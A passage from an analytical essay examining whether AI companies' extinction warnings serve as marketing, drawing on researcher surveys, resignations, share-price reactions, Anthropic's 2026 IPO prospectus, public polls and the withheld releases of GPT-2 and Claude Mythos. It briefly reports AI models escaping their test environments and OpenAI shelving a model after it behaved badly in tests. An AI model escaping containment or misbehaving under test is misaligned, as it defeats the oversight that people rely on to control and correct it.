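| The speakers don't believe what they say | Marx, and Newport as one of two possibilities | The same fear expressed in private, or before it could pay; money given up in order to speak |
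| The speakers are sincere, but their companies repeat the warnings that pay | Calo in Undark; Ng in The Batch | Companies that keep warning when it costs them customers or brings unwelcome laws |
| The warnings promote AI whatever anyone intends | Serazio | Customers and investors who are unmoved or put off |

Kayser-Bril considers two of these. He says company heads may have agreed on their strategy in a secret meeting in spring 2023, as the cigarette makers had done, but he thinks it more likely that they "saw the power" of talking about extinction and kept doing it. In that case, they could also believe the warnings.

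The accusation of lying is the easiest to test, because people leave records of what they thought. The middle accusation is harder to test, because a company employs thousands of people with different opinions, and outsiders would need to know why it publicised some of them and not others. Seymour, for example, describes Hubinger's post about a chance of extinction above 10% as "officially sanctioned, even approved". But Hubinger had presented the figure as his own. Even if Anthropic was happy for him to publish it, the company may have wanted the publicity, or it may simply let its staff speak.

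Whether the warnings promote AI, regardless of the speakers' intentions, depends on how the audience responds, so evidence of what the speakers privately believe can't settle it. Defenders of the companies often prove that a speaker is sincere and then act as if that disproved all three accusations. Critics make the opposite mistake when they infer that a speaker was cynical because the warning attracted attention.

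### What Amodei said before he had a company

The most detailed defence is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, considers three suspected motives (hype, distraction and regulatory capture) and calls all of these stories "clearly false".

His best evidence concerns Amodei. In October 2013 Amodei joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a discussion of strategy for preventing a superintelligence from destroying humanity, and the transcript runs to 62 pages. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety. He already feared that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and he hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate. He published recognisably the same plan in September 2026, when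 critics suspected he had devised it to benefit Anthropic.

Amodei could hardly have been promoting a company in 2013, so this is very strong evidence that he did not invent his fear for commercial reasons. He may still have had Anthropic in mind when he chose the timing or wording of some later warnings. The evidence for Altman is weaker, because his remark about the end of the world dates from June 2015, only months before OpenAI began. Seymour also points out that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI, as a counterweight to DeepMind. The founders may well have been sincere, but from the start this fear also gave them a reason to ask people for money and labour.

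Alexander tells another story from 2017 that supports the critics more than he acknowledges. Amodei had hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley told executives that a coalition of labs might prevent a "catastrophic" arms race and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

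If Hedley remembers correctly, Amodei was sincere, and he was working beside a leader who judged safety proposals by whether they helped OpenAI win. That is close to the second accusation, that worried staff supply the warnings and executives with other priorities decide how the company will use them. Brockman's questions don't show that OpenAI later used warnings this way, but Amodei's sincerity doesn't rule it out.

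### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander also argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are "just as concerned" as those who work for them. If he is right, the companies can't have made up the danger to sell products, because people with nothing to sell believe in it too.

He relies on surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The fullest published account is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025, which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The October 2023 survey received replies from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers gave each person only some of the questions,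 and tested several wordings on random groups.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people estimated the chance that advances in AI would either wipe out humanity or severely and permanently disempower it. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years.

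Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, 48% of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Alexander reports that more than half of the 1,580 researchers who answered the 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He says most of the researchers were academics without a company affiliation.

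The surveys' question combined extinction with permanent loss of power, so nobody knows how many respondents were thinking of only the loss of power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that the people who reply to such surveys may over-represent researchers who expect a lot from AI, although Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates.

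Small changes of wording also made a large difference to other answers. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, which means almost the same thing, the date was 2116. In another comparison, people who had to name a year put even odds 17 years away, while people who had to give probabilities for fixed years put them 34 years away. Respondents evidently didn't have a settled forecast in mind, so a median of 5% is better evidence that they take the danger seriously than that they think it half as likely as Hubinger does.

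Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI research and may not be good at forecasting. Newspapers were less careful. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that followed the survey's first publication were variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, a figure readers could easily have taken for a measurement.

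These limits matter a great deal for estimating how likely extinction is, but less for the accusation of lying. To answer that accusation, it is enough that hundreds of researchers with no company to promote said in a survey that the risk was substantial. Alexander's claim that these researchers are "just as" concerned as company heads goes further than his evidence, because nobody asked company heads the same question in the same way. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is above the median researcher's answer but within the range that many others gave.

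A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), did compare people by employer. It received 111 replies from 1,090 people emailed. Respondents rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People in industry agreed most, averaging 3.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for AI safety researchers. If working for a company made people talk up the danger, industry staff should have agreed least.

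But Field's sample had fewer than 20 people from industry, so their difference from academics could easily be chance, and they may not have worked at frontier companies. The most worried group was the safety researchers, whose job is to study AI's risks. Field surveyed only about ten of them, most from a fellowship that Field also belonged to, but their difference from everyone else is too large to dismiss.

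### Selection for belief

A better objection builds on that last result. Companies such as Anthropic recruit people who want to work on AI safety, and people who think the danger is imaginary seldom apply for those jobs. It is therefore unsurprising that the staff are sincere, and their sincerity gives outsiders little reason to agree with them.

Two days after Coxon's resignation, the political scientist David Karpf wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) that the warnings are not "just marketing hype" and that the people issuing them believe them. He says that almost everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking, and that their careers, fortunes and relationships are tied to it. In his view, they have "talked themselves into" the same extreme conclusions, and the resulting hype is a by-product.

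Selection can produce groups with very unusual views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who had chosen to attend a Harvard University event on the subject and were not paid to fear AI. Before anyone had spoken, their median answer to a similar question about extinction or disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' median.

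Karpf's account works less well for people outside this community. The thousands of researchers who answered Grace's surveys publish at general AI conferences, and many of Field's respondents barely knew the community's ideas. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. "Concerned" is a weak word, as in the public polls, but Rationalist enthusiasm can't explain all of that agreement. Karpf also calls Rationalism "essentially a cult", which makes it easy to forget that a closely knit group can be right.

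### Giving up money to speak

Some people have made personal sacrifices to issue a warning. Economists call an act a costly signal if someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by doing it. Alexander's clearest example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit research organisation, and later spoke of a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level.

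Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a less clear case than Alexander suggests. Coxon gave up only shares he had yet to earn and kept his shares in OpenAI, whereas Alexander writes that he was "likely giving up millions of dollars in equity". Karpf predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. Even if Karpf was right, that job would probably pay much less than a frontier company that is about to sell shares to the public, so resigning still seems to have cost Coxon a lot of money.

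Alexander also counts Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the experts without ties to a major AI company. That is true of Bengio, but Hinton quit Google, so he belongs with the people who left. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. If financial interest explained who warns, we would expect LeCun to be the one warning.

Kokotajlo's refusal shows that he meant what he said, but it is not evidence of whether Altman does. Company heads who issue warnings have kept their shares and their jobs. Kayser-Bril complains that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed it. The letter asked every laboratory to stop together, so an executive who carried on when the others did had broken no promise, though he had also given up nothing for his opinion.

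### Companies that don't warn

Another common defence against the charge of marketing is that every AI company would talk about extinction if doing so sold AI. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek have not made extinction a theme of their public statements, and when LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist he mocked people who did. People sometimes wrongly add Musk's xAI to this list. Musk had been saying for years that AI could make humanity extinct, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his estimate of the probability of doom as 10% to 30%.

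The other companies' silence counts against the idea that warnings of danger attract buyers, because such warnings should work for any company with a powerful model. It counts much less against the idea that warnings lead to regulation that helps the companies making them. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek all became known for releasing models that anyone could download and run, and strict licensing could have made such releases impossible. They therefore had a commercial reason to play down the risk, just as companies that sell access to closed models may have had one to stress it.

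The reputation mechanism also predicts that companies will differ, because a company can look more responsible than its rivals only if it says something different from them. This defence therefore counts against only one of the four mechanisms, and Alexander's claim that every version of the marketing argument is false would need more support.

The people who make the marketing argument have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the claim that fear of AI is a "psyop", a covert psychological operation, because they want AI to stay unregulated. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also spread the warnings. Ng says openly that he is "strongly pro open source". He thinks any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about whether a policy would work.

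### Can someone believe this and keep building?

Newport thinks the companies are acting wrongly whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they believe their products might destroy humanity, the only moral response is to stop building them at once and do everything possible to stop the other companies. If they don't believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few shareholders.

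He leaves out people who believe it and think that stopping would make things worse. Seymour describes their reasoning as "The risk is the justification", meaning that if careful people don't build AI, careless people will. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, examines this reasoning in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which is roughly what Coxon did. Alexander opposes it as a general rule and wants to keep another plan available, in which a careful company develops powerful AI as fast as it can, uses its lead to make the AI safer, and releases it just before less careful companies catch up.

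Buterin finds this plan very uncomfortable. He says it sounds wiser than the openly nationalist argument for winning the AI race, but that in practice the two are almost the same. If he is right, nobody can tell what a company's leaders believe from the fact that it keeps building. A frightened idealist following Alexander's plan and a cynic who wants to get rich would both build quickly and talk about danger. Ruling out Newport's first possibility therefore doesn't prove his second, but the companies can't cite their research as proof of good faith either.

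Ng describes how attention and praise might strengthen a sincere belief that AI is dangerous. Someone makes a mild remark about the danger, gets attention and praise for it, and makes a stronger remark next time. After a few rounds, they keep going because they want to be consistent with what they said before. They aren't lying at any point in this account. Ng says he has seen people become more alarmist in this way, though he doesn't name or count them.

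This is plausible, but it is hard to test and easy to misuse. If a critic treats every sign of sincerity as evidence of deeper self-deception, no evidence could clear anyone. The same argument applies to LeCun, who has a company to run and an audience that enjoys hearing that the danger is nonsense. Amodei's record is slight evidence against it in his case, because he was afraid before there was much attention or money to gain from it.

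Motivated belief explains what the companies conclude from the danger more convincingly than it explains their fear, since many people who have never worked for an AI company also fear superintelligence. The companies conclude that the best response is to build it first and raise billions of dollars to do so, which is extremely convenient for the people who run them. That conclusion could still be correct, and Alexander, who doesn't run an AI company, is willing to defend it. But Buterin, whose p(doom) is about 10% according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, rejects it, so a person can fear superintelligence without accepting it. Critics looking for self-interest would do better to examine this conclusion than to question whether Amodei is really afraid.

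Serazio's argument doesn't depend on the speakers' motives. Coxon insisted that the danger was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio replies that the risk can be real while a trillion-dollar share sale is real too. The companies need people to believe that AI is powerful enough to justify what it costs, so the warnings are part of the pitch, "intentional or not". Alexander's evidence that the speakers are sincere doesn't answer this point. His other argument, that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", might answer it, because warnings that bring hostile laws and frighten customers would be poor marketing whether or not anyone intended them as marketing.

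Serazio shows why the warnings could work as advertising, but not that they do, and his own research gives some reason for doubt. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Commercials of this kind advertise AI that can organise a book club, help with a child's fan letter or write a eulogy. In their paid advertising, AI companies apparently present AI as a helpful assistant. A defender of the marketing argument could answer that a warning impresses people only because it doesn't look like an advertisement, and that a commercial about extinction would ruin the effect.

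## Do the warnings bring companies customers and money?

No published study appears to have tested whether an extinction warning makes people more likely to buy an AI product, invest in the company behind it or apply for a job there. The indirect evidence gives little support to this part of the marketing argument. Anthropic raised a record sum on the stock market two months after the loudest warnings so far, but it played down the danger when addressing investors, who had other reasons to buy. Much of the public dislikes AI, mostly over jobs, bills and other issues that have little to do with extinction.

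### What a direct test would look like

If warnings work as advertising, hearing one should make people think AI is more capable, and that belief should make them more willing to pay for it. A researcher could test both steps by showing a warning to a randomly chosen half of a group and a neutral text about AI to the other half, then asking everyone how capable they think an AI product is and whether they would subscribe.

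The experiment by Hou and colleagues, in which 97 Americans read articles about catastrophic risks, comes closest. The researchers asked whether AI would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and whether people would prefer an AI in those jobs. The answers are reasonable stand-ins for how powerful people think AI is and how much they want it. But the researchers included the frightening text only to check that a single reading could change opinions at all, and they asked nothing about buying. People who read it thought worse of AI in general, which seems bad for sales, although people do buy things they consider bad for society.

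*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that answer health questions, measured something closer to a purchase. After reading about risks, participants compared a chatbot with an existing alternative for a particular task. The risks were everyday ones, but the same question would work after an extinction warning. It would also be cheap to ask, since Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 per person, or about $15,000 for all 900 responses. AI companies could easily have run such tests in private.

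### Share prices

An event study estimates how investors react to news by comparing a company's share price in the days around an announcement with what movements in the whole market would predict, and attributing the difference to the news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) is an event study of several Anthropic announcements from early 2026. Around the 24 February announcement, shares fell most at the firms whose revenue was most threatened by faster modernisation. Around a 5 March report on the labour market, shares in service vendors hardly moved on average, while those of financial companies did worse. The study is exploratory, but it suggests that investors react when an AI company shows what its technology could do to another firm's business. It doesn't cover extinction warnings, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time.

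*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) covers a longer period, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025. It sorts the articles by subject and tests whether shares that tend to move with news about one kind of risk earn different average returns. Only misinformation showed a consistent effect. The paper's explanation is that heavy coverage of misinformation tends to signal clearer AI policy, which is unrelated to making the technology look powerful. The result is only weak evidence against the marketing argument, because the data end before the warnings of 2026 and cover the market as a whole.

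Investors had their first chance to react to Amodei's call for slower development on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after he made it. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell 0.6%. Among chipmakers, Nvidia fell 3.4% and Micron 5.3%. But other AI companies gained that morning. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported rises of almost 2% for Alphabet, Google's owner, 1.6% for Microsoft and about 1.4% for Meta.

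Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, attributed the split to how a slowdown in AI progress would affect each group. Companies that buy chips could stop building data centres and keep earning from the ones they have, while companies that sell chips would lose orders. If he is right, investors were working out who would spend less, and may not have changed their opinion of AI's power. Luria doubted that a slowdown would happen, since no company had announced a halt to training.

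Other news that day could also have lowered share prices. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%, and investors expected interest rates to rise. A better date for testing the marketing argument would be 9 September, the day after Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, because investors had by then heard a vivid warning of extinction but Amodei hadn't yet asked the industry to slow down.

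### The timing of Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft plan to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had also filed by 9 June, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). The two companies were competing for the same money, and the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* cited analysts who thought going first could be decisive because investors might not want to fund two such large offerings at once.

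| Date in 2026 | Share sales | Warnings and calls to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially | |
| By 9 June | OpenAI files | |
| 28 July | | More than 1,200 AI employees ask for tools to slow development |
| 8 September | | Coxon resigns, and Hubinger puts the risk above 10% |
| 12 September | | Amodei calls for slower development |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | |
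| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading | |

All three warnings in the table came between Anthropic's filing and its sale, as a critic would expect. But AI companies raise money so often that most warnings will fall near some funding round. A fairer test would check whether, over several years, more warnings came in the months before funding rounds than in the months after. The September warnings also came after AI models escaped from their test environments, which would have caused alarm whatever the companies' financial plans.

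Anthropic's IPO was a success by most standards. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record that SpaceX set in June. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that this gain came on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. Warnings of extinction evidently didn't deter enough investors to spoil the offering.

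It is much harder to show that the warnings attracted investors. Anthropic was growing very fast, and investors had already given it $141 billion before its IPO. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, put the company's value at just over $1.3 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. The warnings may have had no part in that shortfall either, because investors were also worried about the debt behind data centres, a scandal at Nvidia and a hostile new Congress.

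Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested another reason for a lower price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Some investors might pay less for shares in a company that could put safety before profit. If so, a warning could lower the price by reminding them that the company might act on it.

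### What Anthropic told investors about extinction

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor" and wrote a spoof version for the lawyers. In its real prospectus, which came out on 26 October, Anthropic said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also acknowledged this concern among its own staff and said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

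*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus contained 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Mills called Anthropic's the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Most of the section, however, covered matters other than the dangers of AI, such as competition, computing costs and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Companies also list risks because the law requires it and investors can sue over hidden risks. The section's length is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic thought warnings of danger would help sell shares.

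We can learn more about that from what Anthropic chose to emphasize. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who worries about extinction himself, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played the danger down "quite a lot" and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about the risks to everyone other than investors. These judgements are compatible with Mills' astonishment, because the warnings were extreme for a prospectus even though they were mild by Anthropic's standards.

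If Anthropic believed that fear of extinction attracted investors, it missed a good opportunity to use that fear in its prospectus, which hardly mentions doom. A defender of the marketing argument could reply that investors had already heard the warnings, and that lawyers keep the language of any prospectus dry. A stronger point for the argument is that, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Amodei warns about the same process in his essays, so he is offering investors the very ability that frightens him, although the prospectus presents it as a source of revenue.

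### Corporate customers

Anthropic talks about danger more than most of its competitors, and it has sold a great deal to businesses. In April 2026, Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* put Anthropic's latest reported annualized revenue at $30 billion, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI, and said that Anthropic was closing in on OpenAI's share of corporate customers. The two companies count revenue differently, since Anthropic includes money that it later passes on to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while OpenAI leaves out Microsoft's share. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's figure was $8 billion too high, which would put it below OpenAI's.

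Changes in model quality seem to explain Anthropic's sales better than its warnings do. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered slow by the company's standards. He blamed models that customers liked less and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. The July statement and the September warnings both came in that quarter, but there is no sign in the figures that they brought a rush of customers. This is a rough test, because the loudest warnings came in the last few weeks of the quarter and companies take time to sign contracts.

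Dresser, whose job is to sell AI to businesses, evidently saw Anthropic's talk of danger as a sales weakness that OpenAI could exploit. In the same memo she wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", on restriction and on the belief that a few powerful people should be in charge of AI. She promised that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". She was trying to encourage her own staff, so her assessment isn't neutral, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called her description of Anthropic a caricature.

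Anthropic's reputation for caution has also lost it a very large customer, the federal government. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere. The dispute was about particular uses of AI and had little to do with extinction, but it counts against the idea that a company can win business at little expense by looking more responsible than its competitors.

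### What the advertisements say

Because companies pay for every second of a television commercial and usually study its effect on sales, their commercials are some evidence of what they think persuades ordinary customers. The AI commercials that Serazio studied were cheerful, although he believes that doom sells. He argues that because AI is "artificial" by definition, companies have to make it seem authentic enough for personal tasks like writing a eulogy. A warning that AI might cause human extinction would presumably make this harder.

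Viewers seem to prefer even more modest promises. *Commercials for AI* (2025), a study by UserTesting, a company that sells product testing, recorded people's reactions to leading AI advertisements. The most popular ones told relatable stories about how AI could help someone, but many viewers still wanted to know more precisely what to do with it. This suggests that consumers want a use for AI, which a warning that it could end the world doesn't give them. Investors and corporate buyers may respond differently, because they can put a price on AI's power before they know exactly how they will use it.

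### Engineers and researchers

Warnings may do more for recruitment than for sales. People who fear AI often want to work where they could make it safer, and a company that admits the danger will appeal to them more than one that dismisses it. A few exceptional researchers can also be worth more to an AI company than many subscribers. But there are no published figures on whether job applications rise after a warning, so this is a plausible guess.

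Warnings can also help employees decide to leave. Coxon resigned because he took the danger seriously, and his post gave colleagues who agreed with him a reason to consider doing the same. One of Semafor's spoof risk factors was that employees might quit if the company stopped letting them frighten everyone on social media. A company may well tolerate alarming posts to keep its staff happy, whatever effect the posts have on sales.

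### Why so many people dislike AI

The public is the audience most clearly hostile to AI. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, partly blames the industry's "fearmongering" and takes the figures to mean that people trust AI less the more they see of it. But the share who were more concerned than excited has hardly changed since 2023, even though people have seen far more of AI since then.

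In 2023, young adults were more worried about extinction than older adults but less hostile to AI, which suggests that fear of extinction did not cause this hostility. In April, YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Yet in Pew's survey that year, only 42% of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 61% of the oldest group.

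Young adults have since caught up, and in 2026, 55% of them were more concerned than excited. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Pew's figures don't prove that one change caused the other, but worry about jobs fits the timing better than worry about extinction, which YouGov found at about the same level in 2026 as in 2023. Company heads have also warned about job losses, and those warnings may have damaged the industry's reputation even if the extinction warnings didn't.

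Opposition to data centres has more local causes. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, as Political Wire reported in "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" (November 2026). They would have had reason to vote the same way even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

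Hostility has occasionally turned violent. In April 2026, according to a criminal complaint described by Platformer, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Platformer gives no motive for the attack on Altman's house, and without one it would be wrong to attribute it to extinction warnings.

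Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that AI executives "co-created" the public's disdain by saying for years that the technology was imminent and dangerous. That is partly right, since people could hardly have ignored a decade of such statements. But Americans' expectations of harm in their own daily lives were about the same after the September warnings, the most widely heard of all, as they had been in March. Extinction warnings probably add something to AI's unpopularity, but judging by the polls, other complaints add much more.

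### The industry tries a happier message

After the attack on his home, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", though in the same post he called anxiety about AI justified. When OpenAI filed for its share sale in June, he published a post arguing that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments. By August he was criticising the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses and failing to explain AI's benefits. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) reports that he wanted the industry to talk about personal freedom instead, for example by showing how AI could help people start small businesses.

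Hannah Wong, OpenAI's former communications director, gave similar advice that month. *'Stop with the manifestos', OpenAI's former communications director says* (Combs, 2026) reports that she wanted companies to show how their products improve people's lives and to stop writing long essays. Communications directors know a fair amount about what the public responds to, and Wong apparently thought manifestos didn't work. Altman's complaint is harder to interpret because he may have been criticising Anthropic, as Dresser had done, and had himself issued such warnings for years.

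OpenAI's new message lasted about three weeks. In September Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and in an interview advertised alongside Roytburg's article he said that AI beyond human control was "absolutely" possible. His statements look more like reactions to events than like a plan to sell AI through either fear or optimism. What he said in August would have undermined a campaign based on fear, and he dropped the optimism in September, just as the company was preparing to offer shares.

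## What happened with models called too dangerous to release?

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared a wave of fake text, but the company found almost no sign of one over the next nine months. Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos in 2026 have held up much better, although the company began selling a similar model to the public only two months later. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had behaved badly in tests. That decision is the hardest of the three to explain as marketing. None of them was about extinction, but outsiders can compare each with what happened afterwards.

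### GPT-2

GPT-2, an ancestor of today's chatbots, could continue any passage a person gave it. In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), OpenAI said people might misuse such a system to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI kept back the full model, its training data and its training code, and released a version about 8% of the size. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the post.

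In the post, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. The headlines were more definite, such as Wired's "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", which the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton cited in a post reproduced by Zeus News. According to The Next Web, OpenAI later explained that it hadn't known GPT-2 to be dangerous but hadn't been sure that it wasn't.

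Many researchers were scornful. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, so perhaps people should stop making babies. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academics in the field as largely negative, with some saying that OpenAI could only be after media hype. Their best evidence was that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the launch. One researcher, Matt Gardner, complained that reporters had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Briefing reporters first was an odd way to begin a discussion with other researchers about what they should publish, but advance briefings are routine, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI invented the danger.

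OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Four research institutions studied the larger versions early, under non-commercial agreements. Meanwhile, students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, who later signed the pause letter, also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

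When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they watched public forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some people discussing misuse, but nobody with the skills or plans to carry it out. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch, so the warning had apparently given some people the idea. The discussion had declined by mid-May. They concluded that unskilled users were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought, but they couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

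OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. However, OpenAI was wrong to expect that people would soon use it in such ways. The delay may have prevented some misuse, but it can't fully explain why the prediction was wrong, because the version released in August was almost as convincing (6.72) and had been public for months.

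Opinion on the experiment stayed divided. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that secrecy mostly slowed defenders, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they generated.

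### Claude Mythos and the bomb shelter

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

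Anthropic said it did not plan to make this model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It promised them a combined total of up to $100 million of free use. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

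The software developer Simon Willison thought the security risks were credible and the restriction was a reasonable trade-off. In podcast remarks reported in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Sam Altman granted that some of the safety concerns were real, but said "fear-based marketing" was probably the best way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few supposedly trustworthy people. He compared Anthropic to a company that says it has built a bomb and is about to drop it on your head, then offers to sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million, if it picks you as a customer.

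Altman was right that Anthropic chose its customers and offered them protection from something it had built. He was less fair about the money, because Anthropic was at first giving away $100 million worth of use, not charging customers that amount. The danger also didn't depend on Anthropic releasing its model, since the company expected others to build equally capable models soon.

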